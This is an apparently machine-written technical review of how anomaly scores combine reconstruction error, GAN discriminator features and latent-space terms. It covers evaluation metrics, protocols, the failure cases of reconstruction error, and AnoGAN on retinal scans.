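# Anomaly scores that combine reconstruction error, discriminator features and latent-space terms

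## Anomaly scores and the models that supply them

An anomaly score is a number given to an input, such as an image, a heart recording or a log of network traffic. The higher the number, the less the input resembles a model's training data. Banks use anomaly detection to find fraudulent payments, manufacturers to find damaged products, and radiology researchers to look for lesions in brain scans. The scores often come from generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. A generative model can supply several scores for the same input, and since 2017 researchers have been adding them together.

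These detectors learn from normal data alone, mostly because little else is available. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available rarely cover everything that could go wrong. It formally defines an anomaly as an input to which the true distribution of normal data gives a very low probability density. The negative logarithm of that density would then be a good score. Nobody knows the density for photographs or brain scans, so detectors use substitutes that should rise as the density falls.

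The operator picks a threshold and treats every input that scores above it as an anomaly. The threshold can be set by scoring some normal inputs held back from training and taking, say, their 99th percentile, which yields about one false alarm per hundred normal inputs. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In Ruff and colleagues' example, a bank with a fixed number of fraud analysts wants the few alarms they can handle each day to be actual fraud, while a card company that freezes cards automatically must cap its false alarms.

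### What an autoencoder, a VAE and a GAN take in and put out

Take a small grey picture of a handwritten 7, 28 pixels by 28, which a computer stores as 784 numbers.

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the picture's 784 numbers into a much shorter list, say 32 numbers, called the latent code. The decoder turns the code back into 784 numbers, which form a rebuilt picture. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt pictures are close to the originals. Without a restriction such as the short code, the networks could simply copy any input, and the copying error would carry no information. The short code forces them to use regularities in the training pictures, such as the way pen strokes join. The hope is that a decoder trained only on digits will rebuild a picture of a shoe badly.

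A variational autoencoder (VAE) has the same two parts, but its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of the 32 numbers in the code. These define a distribution of possible codes, and the decoder works from a random draw from it. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the distribution departs from a standard bell curve centred on zero. The penalty pushes the codes of ordinary pictures into a known region. A random draw from that region should decode into a plausible new digit, and a code far outside it may indicate an anomaly.

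A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes 32 random numbers as input, rather than a picture, and outputs a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and outputs an estimate of the probability that it is real rather than generated. Training alternates between the two, so that the discriminator gets better at telling real pictures from generated ones and the generator gets better at producing pictures that the discriminator rates as real.

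For anomaly detection this design leaves a gap. As Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, note, a standard GAN yields neither a likelihood nor a latent code for a given picture. One remedy is to search for the code whose generated picture comes closest to the input:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \mathrm{dist}(x, G(z))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $G$ the generator and $z$ the code. The search needs many optimisation steps for each new image. The other remedy is to train an encoder alongside the generator and discriminator, so that the encoder gives the code in one pass. Zenati and colleagues did this and reported that scoring was several hundred times faster than with the search.

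Once an input $x$ has a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x} = G(z)$, where $G$ now denotes a decoder or a generator, we can look for signs of an anomaly in three places.

| Family of score terms | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Distance between the pixels of $x$ and $\hat{x}$ | Autoencoder, VAE, or GAN with a search or an encoder |
| Discriminator features | Distance between an inner layer's activations for $x$ and for $\hat{x}$ | GAN, or an autoencoder trained with a discriminator |
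| Latent term | How unusual the code is, or how far the code of $x$ lies from the code of $\hat{x}$ | Any model with an encoder |

The features in the middle row are the many intermediate values from which the discriminator computes its final output, a single number used to classify the input as real or generated. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) names AnoGAN, a 2017 system, as the first GAN-based anomaly detector. AnoGAN added a feature distance to the reconstruction error.

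Newer detectors often take their reconstructions from diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. In *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025) found 33 brain-imaging studies published between 2018 and December 2025 that met their criteria. Eleven used diffusion models, nine autoencoders, nine VAEs and four GANs.

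### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers evaluate an anomaly score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies detected against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so it is easy to calculate by hand.

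Suppose four normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three anomalies score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The anomalies at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than three of the normal inputs, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all four. The anomaly therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal input, which gives an AUROC of 0.833. Many papers would print this as 83.3. A tied pair counts as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal data.

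The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. Adding a second term can reorder the inputs and so raise or lower the AUROC.

FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In-distribution inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD inputs come from a different one. A lower FPR95 is better. With only four normal inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold has to be just above 0.6. Two of the three anomalies fall below it, which gives a poor FPR95 of 67%, even though the AUROC for the same seven scores is respectable. Without the normal input at 0.6, the AUROC would be 1 and the FPR95 zero.

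Neither number reflects how rare anomalies are in practice. If ten of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, a threshold that catches nine of them and flags 5% of the normal inputs produces about 500 false alarms along with the nine true ones. For such cases, Ruff and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A common estimate of that area is average precision. Its drawback is that the baseline changes between test sets, since a random detector's average precision equals the share of anomalies in the test set.

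### Evaluation protocols

Real anomalies are scarce, so researchers usually build their tests from labelled image collections. A popular choice is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The three common ways of deciding which images count as normal give very different results.

Under the one-vs-rest protocol, the model trains on a single class, such as cats, and the other nine classes serve as anomalies. Experimenters repeat this for each class and average the ten results. *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (2021) describes this as the set-up of virtually all papers on deep anomaly detection at leading venues, and Zenati and colleagues used it too. The leave-one-class-out protocol, which *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) calls the less common of the two, treats nine classes as normal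 and the tenth as the anomaly. Di Mattia and colleagues used it to compare GAN-based detectors on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Their figures are not comparable with those of Zenati and colleagues, because the protocols differ and Di Mattia and colleagues reported precision-recall areas instead of AUROC.

The number of classes treated as normal has a large effect on the scores. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) reports results for the same detectors on CIFAR-10 with one normal class and with nine. Its own method, which measures how far an image lies from its nearest training images in the features of a pretrained network, reached an AUROC of 92.5 with one normal class and 71.7 with nine. An older method based on recognising geometric transformations fell from 86.0 to 61.7. A reader who compared the older method's 86.0 in one paper with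 the newer method's 71.7 in another would wrongly conclude that the older method was better.

Park, Moon and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for the drop in *What is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*. A detector that ignores classes draws one boundary around all its normal data. If those data form several separate clusters, the boundary has to be loose, so anomalies between the clusters fall inside it. To address this, they sorted the normal images into clusters and trained a classifier on the cluster labels. On the animal classes of CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 72.8, compared with 67.7 for the best of five one-class methods.

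Papers disagree on which protocol is closer to real use. *Anomaly Detection via Multi-Scale Contrasted Memory* (2022) defends one-vs-rest as a realistic challenge. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, advise against it because people who model a single class in practice are usually looking for subtle variations of the same object, not for entirely different objects. They recommend holding out one class instead. *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025), a paper on time series, also favors using many normal classes, because normal data are seldom uniform in practice. That seems the stronger case for settings such as hospitals or roads, though a factory line that photographs only one product does have one normal class.

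In the remaining protocol, a model trains on one whole dataset and has to flag images from another. For example, it might train on CIFAR-10 photographs and then have to flag pictures of house numbers from SVHN. In papers, "OOD detection" usually means this protocol. Ahmed and Courville showed how easy it can be. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and tested it against five other image sets. This model doesn't represent shape at all, yet its average precision was between 96.8 and 99.8 on four of the five sets. On held-out CIFAR-10 classes it scored 11.17, where random guessing would give about 10. A high score on a test between datasets may therefore reflect only differences in colour or image processing.

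Even papers that use the same protocol may not be comparable, because of how their authors tuned the models. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, trained more than 1.3 million model instances to find out why published rankings contradict one another. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with one class normal, a GAN trained to match discriminator features came first by a wide margin when they chose its settings with the help of known anomalies, but last when they had only normal data to choose with. For medical imaging, Mahé and colleagues also warn that an AUROC over individual voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) measures something different from an AUROC over slices or patients.

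### Local defects and different kinds of input

Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level sensory anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from high-level semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. In a photograph of the damaged carpet, nearly every pixel is normal and the defect occupies one small patch. The picture of the dog has no such defect, and the dog's fur may match that of some cats so well that the dog is closer to them, pixel by pixel, than other cats are. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, makes the same distinction in statistical terms. A covariate shift changes the appearance but not the category, while a semantic shift changes the category itself.

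The two kinds cause different problems for a score. Suppose a scratch covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and the model rebuilds each scratched pixel with an extra error of 0.5. Averaged over the image, the scratch adds 0.005. If the average error on undamaged images varies by more than that, the score cannot reliably detect the scratch. Many medical and industrial detectors therefore keep the error as a map and look for areas of high error. Mahé and colleagues report that results were typically better for large, compact lesions such as tumours than for small or scattered ones, although the studies differ too much in other respects to attribute this to the lesions alone.

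With a different kind of input, averaging over the whole image is less of a problem, and the difficulty is choosing what to compare. Škvára and colleagues give the example of a detector meant to learn what birds look like. In most bird photographs, the background is sky and fills most of the picture. A detector whose score depends mainly on the background will flag a bird standing on grass as anomalous and accept an airplane in the sky as normal.

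Some anomalies fit neither description. Ruff and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. It reached an AUROC of 100 on digits with added stripes, 53.4 on rotated digits and 40.4 on rescaled ones, so it tended to rank the rescaled digits as more normal than the untouched ones. A GAN-based detector scored 100, 93.2 and 68.1 on the same tests. On photographs of factory products, the better detector depended on the product. The GAN-based detector led on carpet, 83.1 to 36.8, and the autoencoder led on leather, 64.0 to 58.6. Such uneven results are the main argument for combining terms, since one term may catch anomalies that another misses. They also show that a combination can easily do well on one set of anomalies and fail on another.

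Two questions remain. The first is how much each part contributes when a score adds discriminator features or a latent term to reconstruction error, and whether the sum does better than its best part alone. The second is whether a model trained only on ordinary data can recognise unfamiliar inputs at all. Ruff and colleagues note that even models that compute an exact likelihood often give anomalies high likelihoods.

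## Reconstruction error and why it misses some unfamiliar inputs

To compute reconstruction error, an autoencoder encodes the input $x$ as $z = E(x)$ and decodes that code into a copy $\hat{x} = D(z)$. A distance function then compares the copy with the input, usually by one of two formulas:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |x_i - \hat{x}_i| \qquad\qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}$$

Here $i$ runs over the pixels. Many papers report the mean squared error, which is $L_2^2$ divided by the number of pixels. It ranks inputs of equal size in the same order as $L_2$.

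The choice of distance can change which input looks more anomalous. Suppose one copy is off by 0.1 at 100 pixels and another is off by 1 at a single pixel. The $L_1$ distances are 10 and 1, while both $L_2$ distances are 1. $L_2$ therefore gives relatively more weight to a concentrated error, such as a small dark hole, than $L_1$ does. For factory defects, *Noise & Pattern* (Bauer and Müller, 2025) averages neighbouring values in the error map before summing the map, and notes that taking the maximum instead of the sum makes the score less sensitive to defect size.

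### The reconstruction assumption

The score works only if the model rebuilds normal data well and everything else badly. Training adjusts the networks until the error on normal data is small, but no term in the training objective concerns any other input. Whether the model rebuilds other inputs badly therefore depends on how the networks generalise. Collin and De Vleeschouwer (2020), in *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections*, observed that autoencoders often rebuild defects for this reason. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes a good score as one in which the error rises wherever the density of the training data falls.

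A two-dimensional example shows how far the error can differ from that. In it, normal data has a standard deviation of 1 along a horizontal line and 0.1 perpendicular to it. An autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructs this data best by storing only the position along the line, so it projects every point onto the line.

| Point | Position (along, across) | Code | Rebuilt as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
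| A | (8, 0) | 8 | (8, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| C | (0.5, 0.05) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.05 |

C is an ordinary point, half a standard deviation from the centre in each direction. B is five standard deviations out, and a threshold at the 99th percentile of normal errors, about 0.26, flags it. A is eight standard deviations out. If the normal data follow a bell curve in each direction, their density is about 300 million times lower at A than at B. Yet A scores zero, lower than almost every normal point, so any threshold that flags A also flags nearly all the normal data.

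Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives two preconditions for trusting the error. The input's code has to lie among the codes of normal data, and the decoder has to be able to rebuild normal data from those codes. When both hold, the decoder turns an unfamiliar input into something normal, and the copy differs visibly from the input. B fits this description, because its code of 0 is as ordinary as a code can be. A's code of 8 has no normal codes near it, so training had no influence on what the decoder does there. (A Mahalanobis distance on the codes would flag the 8 at once; a later section covers that remedy.)

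### Anomalies that a network rebuilds perfectly

The flat line is more than a toy. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, revisited a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp to prove the same failure for principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method of compression. PCA projects centred data onto $d$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, so a row vector $x$ becomes $\hat{x} = xVV^T$. Now take any list of $d$ numbers $c$ and build the point $a = cV^T$. Since $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

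$$\hat{a} = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

and the error is exactly zero. Nothing limits the size of $c$, so $a$ can lie as far from the data as one likes. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same plane as PCA and inherits the problem.

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes reason that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network behaves linearly there and the flat stretch continues outward. They trained a small network with a one-number code on 100 points from a single cloud. They found a region well outside the cloud where reconstruction was nearly perfect, with lower errors than in much of the area the normal data occupied. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, largely avoided this problem. But when the data formed two clouds, the sigmoid network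 also had low error in a strip between them, where there was no data.

For images, they trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The code had two numbers, so they could search the whole code space on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder and measured the error. One image, decoded from a point far from the training digits' codes, had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. The image shared some strokes with the training digits but resembled none of them. For a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, an image mixing the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training digit was 1.61.

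Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. The constructed images are decoder outputs, so they lie on the model manifold, the set of all images the decoder can produce. Real handwriting never fits exactly onto a two-dimensional surface, so it always leaves some error. The experiment proves that the manifold includes images no one would call normal, but it cannot show how often real anomalies lie there. The failure also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes appeared or disappeared from one training epoch to the next. Users have no anomalies to test with, so they cannot find out whether their own network has the problem.

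Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, ran the missing test on real digits. They rebuilt the 4/5/7 autoencoder and used the other seven digits as anomalies. The AUROC was 0.866, so real anomalies usually scored higher than normal digits. A higher-capacity version of the network produced a large error for an 8 but a small one for a 1, because the 1 lay close to the range of images the network had learned to produce to cover 4, 5 and 7.

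Faults in machinery can be much harder to detect. In *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) argue that reconstruction error measures whether a model can reproduce a state, while detection depends on whether normal operation is likely to enter that state. For example, a pump and a valve may each show an everyday reading, but in a combination that never occurs in normal operation. They used data from two industrial test plants under real attacks, WADI with 123 channels and HAI with 59, and isolated the attacks during which no single channel had an unusual average. On these attacks, reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.490 on WADI and 0.689 on HAI. USAD and TranAD, two widely used reconstruction-based detectors, scored between 0.30 and 0.48. These figures should be read with some caution because WADI supplied only 19 such attack windows, and the selection removed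 the extreme readings that are hardest for an autoencoder to reconstruct. On a third plant, SWaT, the same two detectors reached 0.867 on attacks selected in this way.

### Wide codes and skip connections

The line example fails even with the narrowest possible code. With a wide code, the network can learn the identity map, which narrow codes are meant to prevent. The identity map returns every input unchanged, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. *BoRAD* (2026) calls this failure the identity shortcut and attributes it to excess capacity combined with training that never defines what the model must reject.

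Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on noisy, blurred, rainy and underwater ones. It reconstructed the most blurred photographs almost as accurately as the sharp ones, scoring 62.7 decibels against 63.0, where ten more decibels mean a tenfold smaller squared error. Its average AUROC over 16 tests was 0.504, and chance is 0.5. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) reports that large language models are also prone to the shortcut of copying their input when they serve as reconstructors. It proposes having the model predict data from what came before, so that its input never includes the target it has to produce.

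An autoencoder with a wide code does not always learn the identity map, though. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, trained autoencoders on CIFAR photographs and tested them on the house numbers of SVHN. The AUROC was 0.686 with a narrow code and 0.692 with a code at least as large as the input. They suggest that the optimiser, the small training batches and the penalties on large weights keep the network from copying its input exactly. A code that is too narrow also makes the copies of normal digits worse. In the digit experiments, Yamaç and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893 by widening the code from two numbers to nine.

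Skip connections give an autoencoder another way to copy its input. They carry the output of early encoder layers straight to the matching decoder layers, bypassing the code, which makes the copies sharper. Collin and De Vleeschouwer tested them on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of factory products and materials in 15 categories, with defect-free images for training. Their plain autoencoder reached a mean AUROC of 0.74. With skip connections, the same network copied the defects too, and its mean AUROC fell to 0.62. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Divide-and-Assemble*, also found a drop on the same images, from 0.794 to 0.736.

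The averages combine very different results. In the 2020 study, the score for metal nuts fell from 0.57 to 0.24, while the score for tiles rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in these two categories. They think skip connections help where the texture is uniform, because defects then stand out more. In Yong and Brintrup's tests, skip connections raised the result for CIFAR against SVHN from 0.686 to 0.816 but lowered the result for clothing against handwritten digits from 0.986 to 0.912. Whether the extra detail helps therefore depends on the anomalies, which the designer does not know in advance.

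### Simple inputs

Some inputs are easy to rebuild whatever the model has seen. Zhou's extreme case is an all-black image. If a network has no offset terms, zeros in give zeros out, and the copy is perfect. More generally, a ReLU network acts on any one input as a linear map $\Gamma$ plus an offset $b$, which gives

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \|I - \Gamma\|\,\|x\| + \|b\|$$

An input with a small norm $\|x\|$ therefore cannot have a large error unless the offset is large. The bound is only an upper limit, so an input with a large norm may still have a small error, as A does.

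Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, exposed the bias by swapping the roles of two classes. They worked with images of jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. Jets from light quarks and gluons (QCD jets) are mostly one bright spot, while jets from top quarks have three prongs. An autoencoder trained on 100,000 QCD jets could detect top jets as anomalies, but the same network trained on top jets did worse than chance at finding QCD jets. It had learned to reconstruct the few brightest pixels and ignore most of the dim ones, which is enough for a simple jet but not for a complex one. After changing how they scaled the pixel intensities and measured the error, the team got a detector that worked in both directions, though they said a detector suited to any kind of anomaly was still missing.

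Blur has a similar effect, because it removes the fine detail that is hard to rebuild. In Yamaç and colleagues' photograph tests, a VAE reconstructed sharp images at 27.6 decibels and the most blurred ones at 37.0, so its squared error was nearly nine times smaller on the anomalies. Its AUROC for blur was 0.133. Tests that use only anomalies more complex than the normal data will miss this failure, so Finke and colleagues' swap is an easy check that deserves wider use.

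### Compressed codes and memory modules

Based on his preconditions, Zhou's remedy is to train the model so that the codes of normal data fill a small, known region. Any code outside the region is then suspect, and any code inside it decodes to something normal. Normal images can't be rebuilt if the region is too small, so he rebuilt the features that an image classifier extracts from them instead of their pixels. He started from an existing autoencoder-based method and changed one component at a time, using the 100-class photo collection CIFAR-100 as normal data. The table gives averages over five sets of OOD images, in percent.

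| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method, rebuilds images | 86.3 | 45.9 |
| Rebuilds classifier features | 57.4 | 82.1 |
| Divides the error by the norm of the features | 96.5 | 15.4 |
| Uses class scores as the compressed code | 97.2 | 13.0 |
| Rebuilds layer by layer | 91.1 | 1.6 |
| Keeps scores of normal inputs from collapsing to zero | 98.6 | 5.3 |

The collapse in the second row is another case of the simple-input problem, because classifiers produce features with smaller norms for unfamiliar images. Dividing by the norm brought by far the largest gain. The new way of compressing the code added less than one point, which modestly supports the theory behind the method. The detector also needs a classifier trained on labelled classes, and with a different classifier network it lost its lead over rival methods on several image sets.

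Memory modules restrict the decoder more directly. The network stores patterns learned from normal images and replaces each part of the encoder's output with a weighted mix of them, so the decoder should receive only normal material. Hou and colleagues found that a 2019 version, which stores patterns for single positions, raised the AUROC on MVTec AD only from 0.794 to 0.802. They argue that very small pieces can be combined to fit anything, just as black and white dots can form either vertical or diagonal stripes. Storing larger blocks and adding memories to the skip connections raised the AUROC to 0.845. Dividing the encoder's output into an 8-by-8 grid worked best. A single block produced blurry copies and an AUROC of 0.716, while a 16-by-16 grid gave 0.813 because defects began to reappear. They chose the grid by its results, which a factory without known defects could not do.

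### Corrupted training inputs

Bauer and Müller argue that a tighter code cannot solve the problem because it leaves the training objective unchanged. The alternative is to damage the training images and train the network to return the undamaged originals. Collin and De Vleeschouwer did this by painting an irregular grey blotch on each image. The AUROC rose only from 0.74 to 0.75 for the plain autoencoder, but from 0.62 to 0.89 for the one with skip connections, because that network could now use the connections for fine detail without copying whatever came through them.

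Those results are now history. Bauer and Müller's own version reached 99.9 percent on MVTec AD in 2025, level with the best earlier method in their comparison, where a VAE stood at 86.1. They varied the shape, texture and opacity of the artificial damage and added one further ingredient. With $x$ the clean image, $x'$ its damaged version and $\epsilon$ faint random noise, the network $f$ minimises

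$$\|f(x' + \epsilon) - (x + \epsilon)\|^2$$

Because the noise is also in the target, the network has to repair the damage but keep the noise. When the noise is faint, this effectively penalizes $f$ for departing locally from the identity map, and the penalty helps preserve fine detail in the undamaged parts. Near-identity behaviour is useful on normal regions and harmful only on anomalies.

Yamaç and colleagues explicitly require the copy to resemble the clean original and also to stay at a minimum distance from the damaged input. On the degraded photographs, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. Their training damage included artificial blur but no rain or underwater scenes, yet the method reached 0.946 on rain and 0.967 on underwater scenes. On CIFAR-10 with one normal class, their full method scored 71.7, slightly above the best competing method's 69.6, but they had used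 some anomalies to decide when to stop training.

Artificial damage works best when the real anomalies resemble it. Bauer and Müller limit their claim to local defects such as scratches and dents, and exclude errors such as a wrong number of parts. Yamaç and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the neighbourhoods from which the training damage was drawn. In the line example, damage that moves points off the line would train the network to put them back, which it already does. Point A lies on the line, so its error would stay at zero unless the training damage also moved points far along the line.

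## Discriminator features and their sum with reconstruction error

Computing reconstruction error requires only the generator of a GAN. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real data from generated data, so researchers have tried to derive a second anomaly score from it. Some detectors use the discriminator's output, while others compare an inner layer's activations for the input with those for its reconstruction. Using the output has a basic flaw, although it seems more direct.

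### The discriminator output as a score

A discriminator that rejects generated images might also reject anomalies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) rely on this in *MAD-GAN* to detect attacks on water plants from sensor readings. They reason that a trained discriminator separates fake from real data with high sensitivity, and they equate fake data with anomalies.

But a discriminator learns only from real data and the samples of one generator. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (Šmídl, Bím and Pevný, 2019) quotes a 2017 remark by Ian Goodfellow, who introduced GANs with colleagues in 2014, that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". Goodfellow thought it would help only if the generator's samples resembled the expected anomalies. For example, a generator trained on digits produces some badly formed digits, so its discriminator may respond to a broken pen stroke,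 but it has not been trained on images of other objects, such as shoes.

A short derivation makes the problem exact. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the real data and $p_G(x)$ the density of the generator's products. Training adjusts the discriminator $D$ to maximise the average of $\log D(x)$ over real data plus the average of $\log(1 - D(x))$ over generated data. A single point $x$ contributes

$$p(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

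to that sum. The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - p_G(x)/(1 - D(x))$, and setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + p_G(x)}$$

An anomaly is an input with a very low $p(x)$, but $D^*$ depends only on the ratio of the two densities. Suppose typical normal inputs have a density of about 1 and some strange input has a density of $10^{-9}$. If the generator produces such inputs even more rarely, with $p_G(x) = 10^{-12}$, then $D^*(x) = 0.999$ and the discriminator classifies the input as almost certainly real. If the generator produces them too often, with $p_G(x) = 10^{-6}$, then $D^*(x) = 0.001$, even though the input is just as anomalous as before.

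The generator is trained to make $p_G$ equal to $p$. If this succeeds, $D^*(x)$ is 1/2 wherever the densities are above zero, so the discriminator's output no longer distinguishes between those inputs. Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0 and the training objective doesn't constrain the output. The output there depends on how the network generalises, as reconstruction error does away from the training data.

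Real training stops short of this ideal, so the discriminator's output usually retains some information. That information is about the remaining flaws of one particular generator, and there is less of it when the generator is better. This is a problem for a combined score, because reconstruction error depends on a good generator.

MAD-GAN nevertheless adds the output to the reconstruction error. Li and colleagues cut the sensor recordings into overlapping windows and search for the latent sequence whose generated output best resembles each window. Each time step in a window then gets the score

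$$\lambda \, \mathrm{Res}(x) + (1 - \lambda) \, D(x)$$

where $\mathrm{Res}(x)$ is the sum of the absolute errors over all sensors and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The final score averages over all windows that contain the time step. As printed, the formula has a sign problem. Li and colleagues train $D$ to give high values to real data, so for a suspicious input the first term rises while the second falls. A working version has to reverse one of them, for example by using $1 - D(x)$. They report that MAD-GAN outperformed existing methods on attacks at the SWaT and WADI plants, but a comparison between whole detectors cannot isolate the discriminator's contribution.

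*Deep learning for predicting future lesion emergence in high-risk breast MRI screening* uses the same kind of sum. It adds a discriminator score for the original image patch, weighted by 0.1, to a score for the difference between the original and generated patches.

### Feature matching

Feature matching began as a way to train generators. Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a generator should not simply maximise the discriminator output. It should produce images whose activations in an inner layer of the discriminator have similar statistics to those of real images. For anomaly detection, the same idea gives a distance between an input $x$ and its copy $\hat{x}$:

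$$\sum_j |f_j(x) - f_j(\hat{x})|$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the $j$-th activation in the chosen layer. The discriminator serves only to extract features, and its final verdict plays no part.

An inner layer holds information that the output discards. Suppose the last layer subtracts the second of two features from the first. An input with features (3, 1) and a copy with features (5, 3) both give 2, so the output does not distinguish them, while the L1 distance between their features is 4. Even an ideal discriminator, whose output is 1/2 everywhere, may have informative features, since the last layer can produce a constant output by ignoring them. But the training objective does not guarantee that the features stay informative, so the evidence for using them has to come from experiments.

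Features may also work better than pixels for comparing images because, as Zenati and colleagues point out, two images with similar visual features can be far apart in pixel distance. If a photograph of a picket fence shifts sideways by half the spacing between pickets, many pixels change between light and dark, but the photograph still shows an ordinary fence. A generator that places the pickets slightly wrong would therefore produce a large pixel error on a normal image. Features that respond more to the presence of pickets than to their exact position would reduce that false alarm.

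A feature distance cannot detect an anomaly that the model reconstructs perfectly, because if $\hat{x} = x$, then $f(\hat{x}) = f(x)$ for any features $f$. The model reconstructs point A in the line example perfectly, so A's pixel error, feature distance and any weighted sum of the two are all zero. Adding a feature distance can help only when the reconstruction differs from the input, by changing how much each difference counts. The discriminator's output for A does not depend on the reconstruction, so it could flag A, but GAN training does not ensure that it would.

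### AnoGAN

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2017) introduced AnoGAN, a method for finding signs of disease in retinal scans without labelled examples of disease. The scans came from optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sections of the retina. The team trained a GAN on a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels, cut from 270 scans that contained no retinal fluid.

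AnoGAN finds the code of each new patch $x$ by searching. It draws a random code $z$, generates the patch $G(z)$ and computes two losses:

$$L_R(z) = \sum |x - G(z)| \qquad\qquad L_D(z) = \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|$$

The residual loss $L_R$ compares pixels, and the discrimination loss $L_D$ compares discriminator features. Their weighted sum is

$$L(z) = (1 - \lambda) L_R(z) + \lambda L_D(z)$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. The gradient of this sum shows how to change the code to make the generated patch more like $x$. AnoGAN takes 500 such steps, changing only the code and leaving both networks fixed. The anomaly score is the value of the same sum at the end of the search:

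$$A(x) = (1 - \lambda) R(x) + \lambda D(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ and $D(x)$ are the final values of the two losses, so $D(x)$ is now a feature distance instead of the discriminator output. The feature term helps to choose the copy and also contributes to the final score, so removing it only from the score would not remove its effect on the search.

The team chose $\lambda = 0.1$ in earlier experiments on face images. The value does not mean that features supply a tenth of the score, because $R$ adds up 4,096 pixel differences while $D$ adds up differences in features with a scale of their own. (A later section covers how to choose such weights.)

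The test set had 8,192 patches from ten more healthy cases and ten cases with retinal fluid. A patch counted as anomalous if experts had marked at least one pixel in it as fluid. The table compares AnoGAN with three alternatives. The last two columns give percentages at the threshold that maximises their sum.

| Detector | Terms in the score | AUROC | Fluid patches flagged | Other patches accepted |
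|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | Pixels and features | 0.89 | 72.8% | 89.3% |
| Variant of AnoGAN | Pixels and discriminator output for the copy | 0.88 | 76.3% | 84.8% |
| Discriminator alone | Discriminator output for the input | 0.72 | 51.2% | 89.7% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | Pixels and features | 0.73 | 70.1% | 66.6% |

The discriminator alone did much better than chance, so its output can have some value in some applications despite the theoretical objection. However, it missed nearly half of the patches with fluid.

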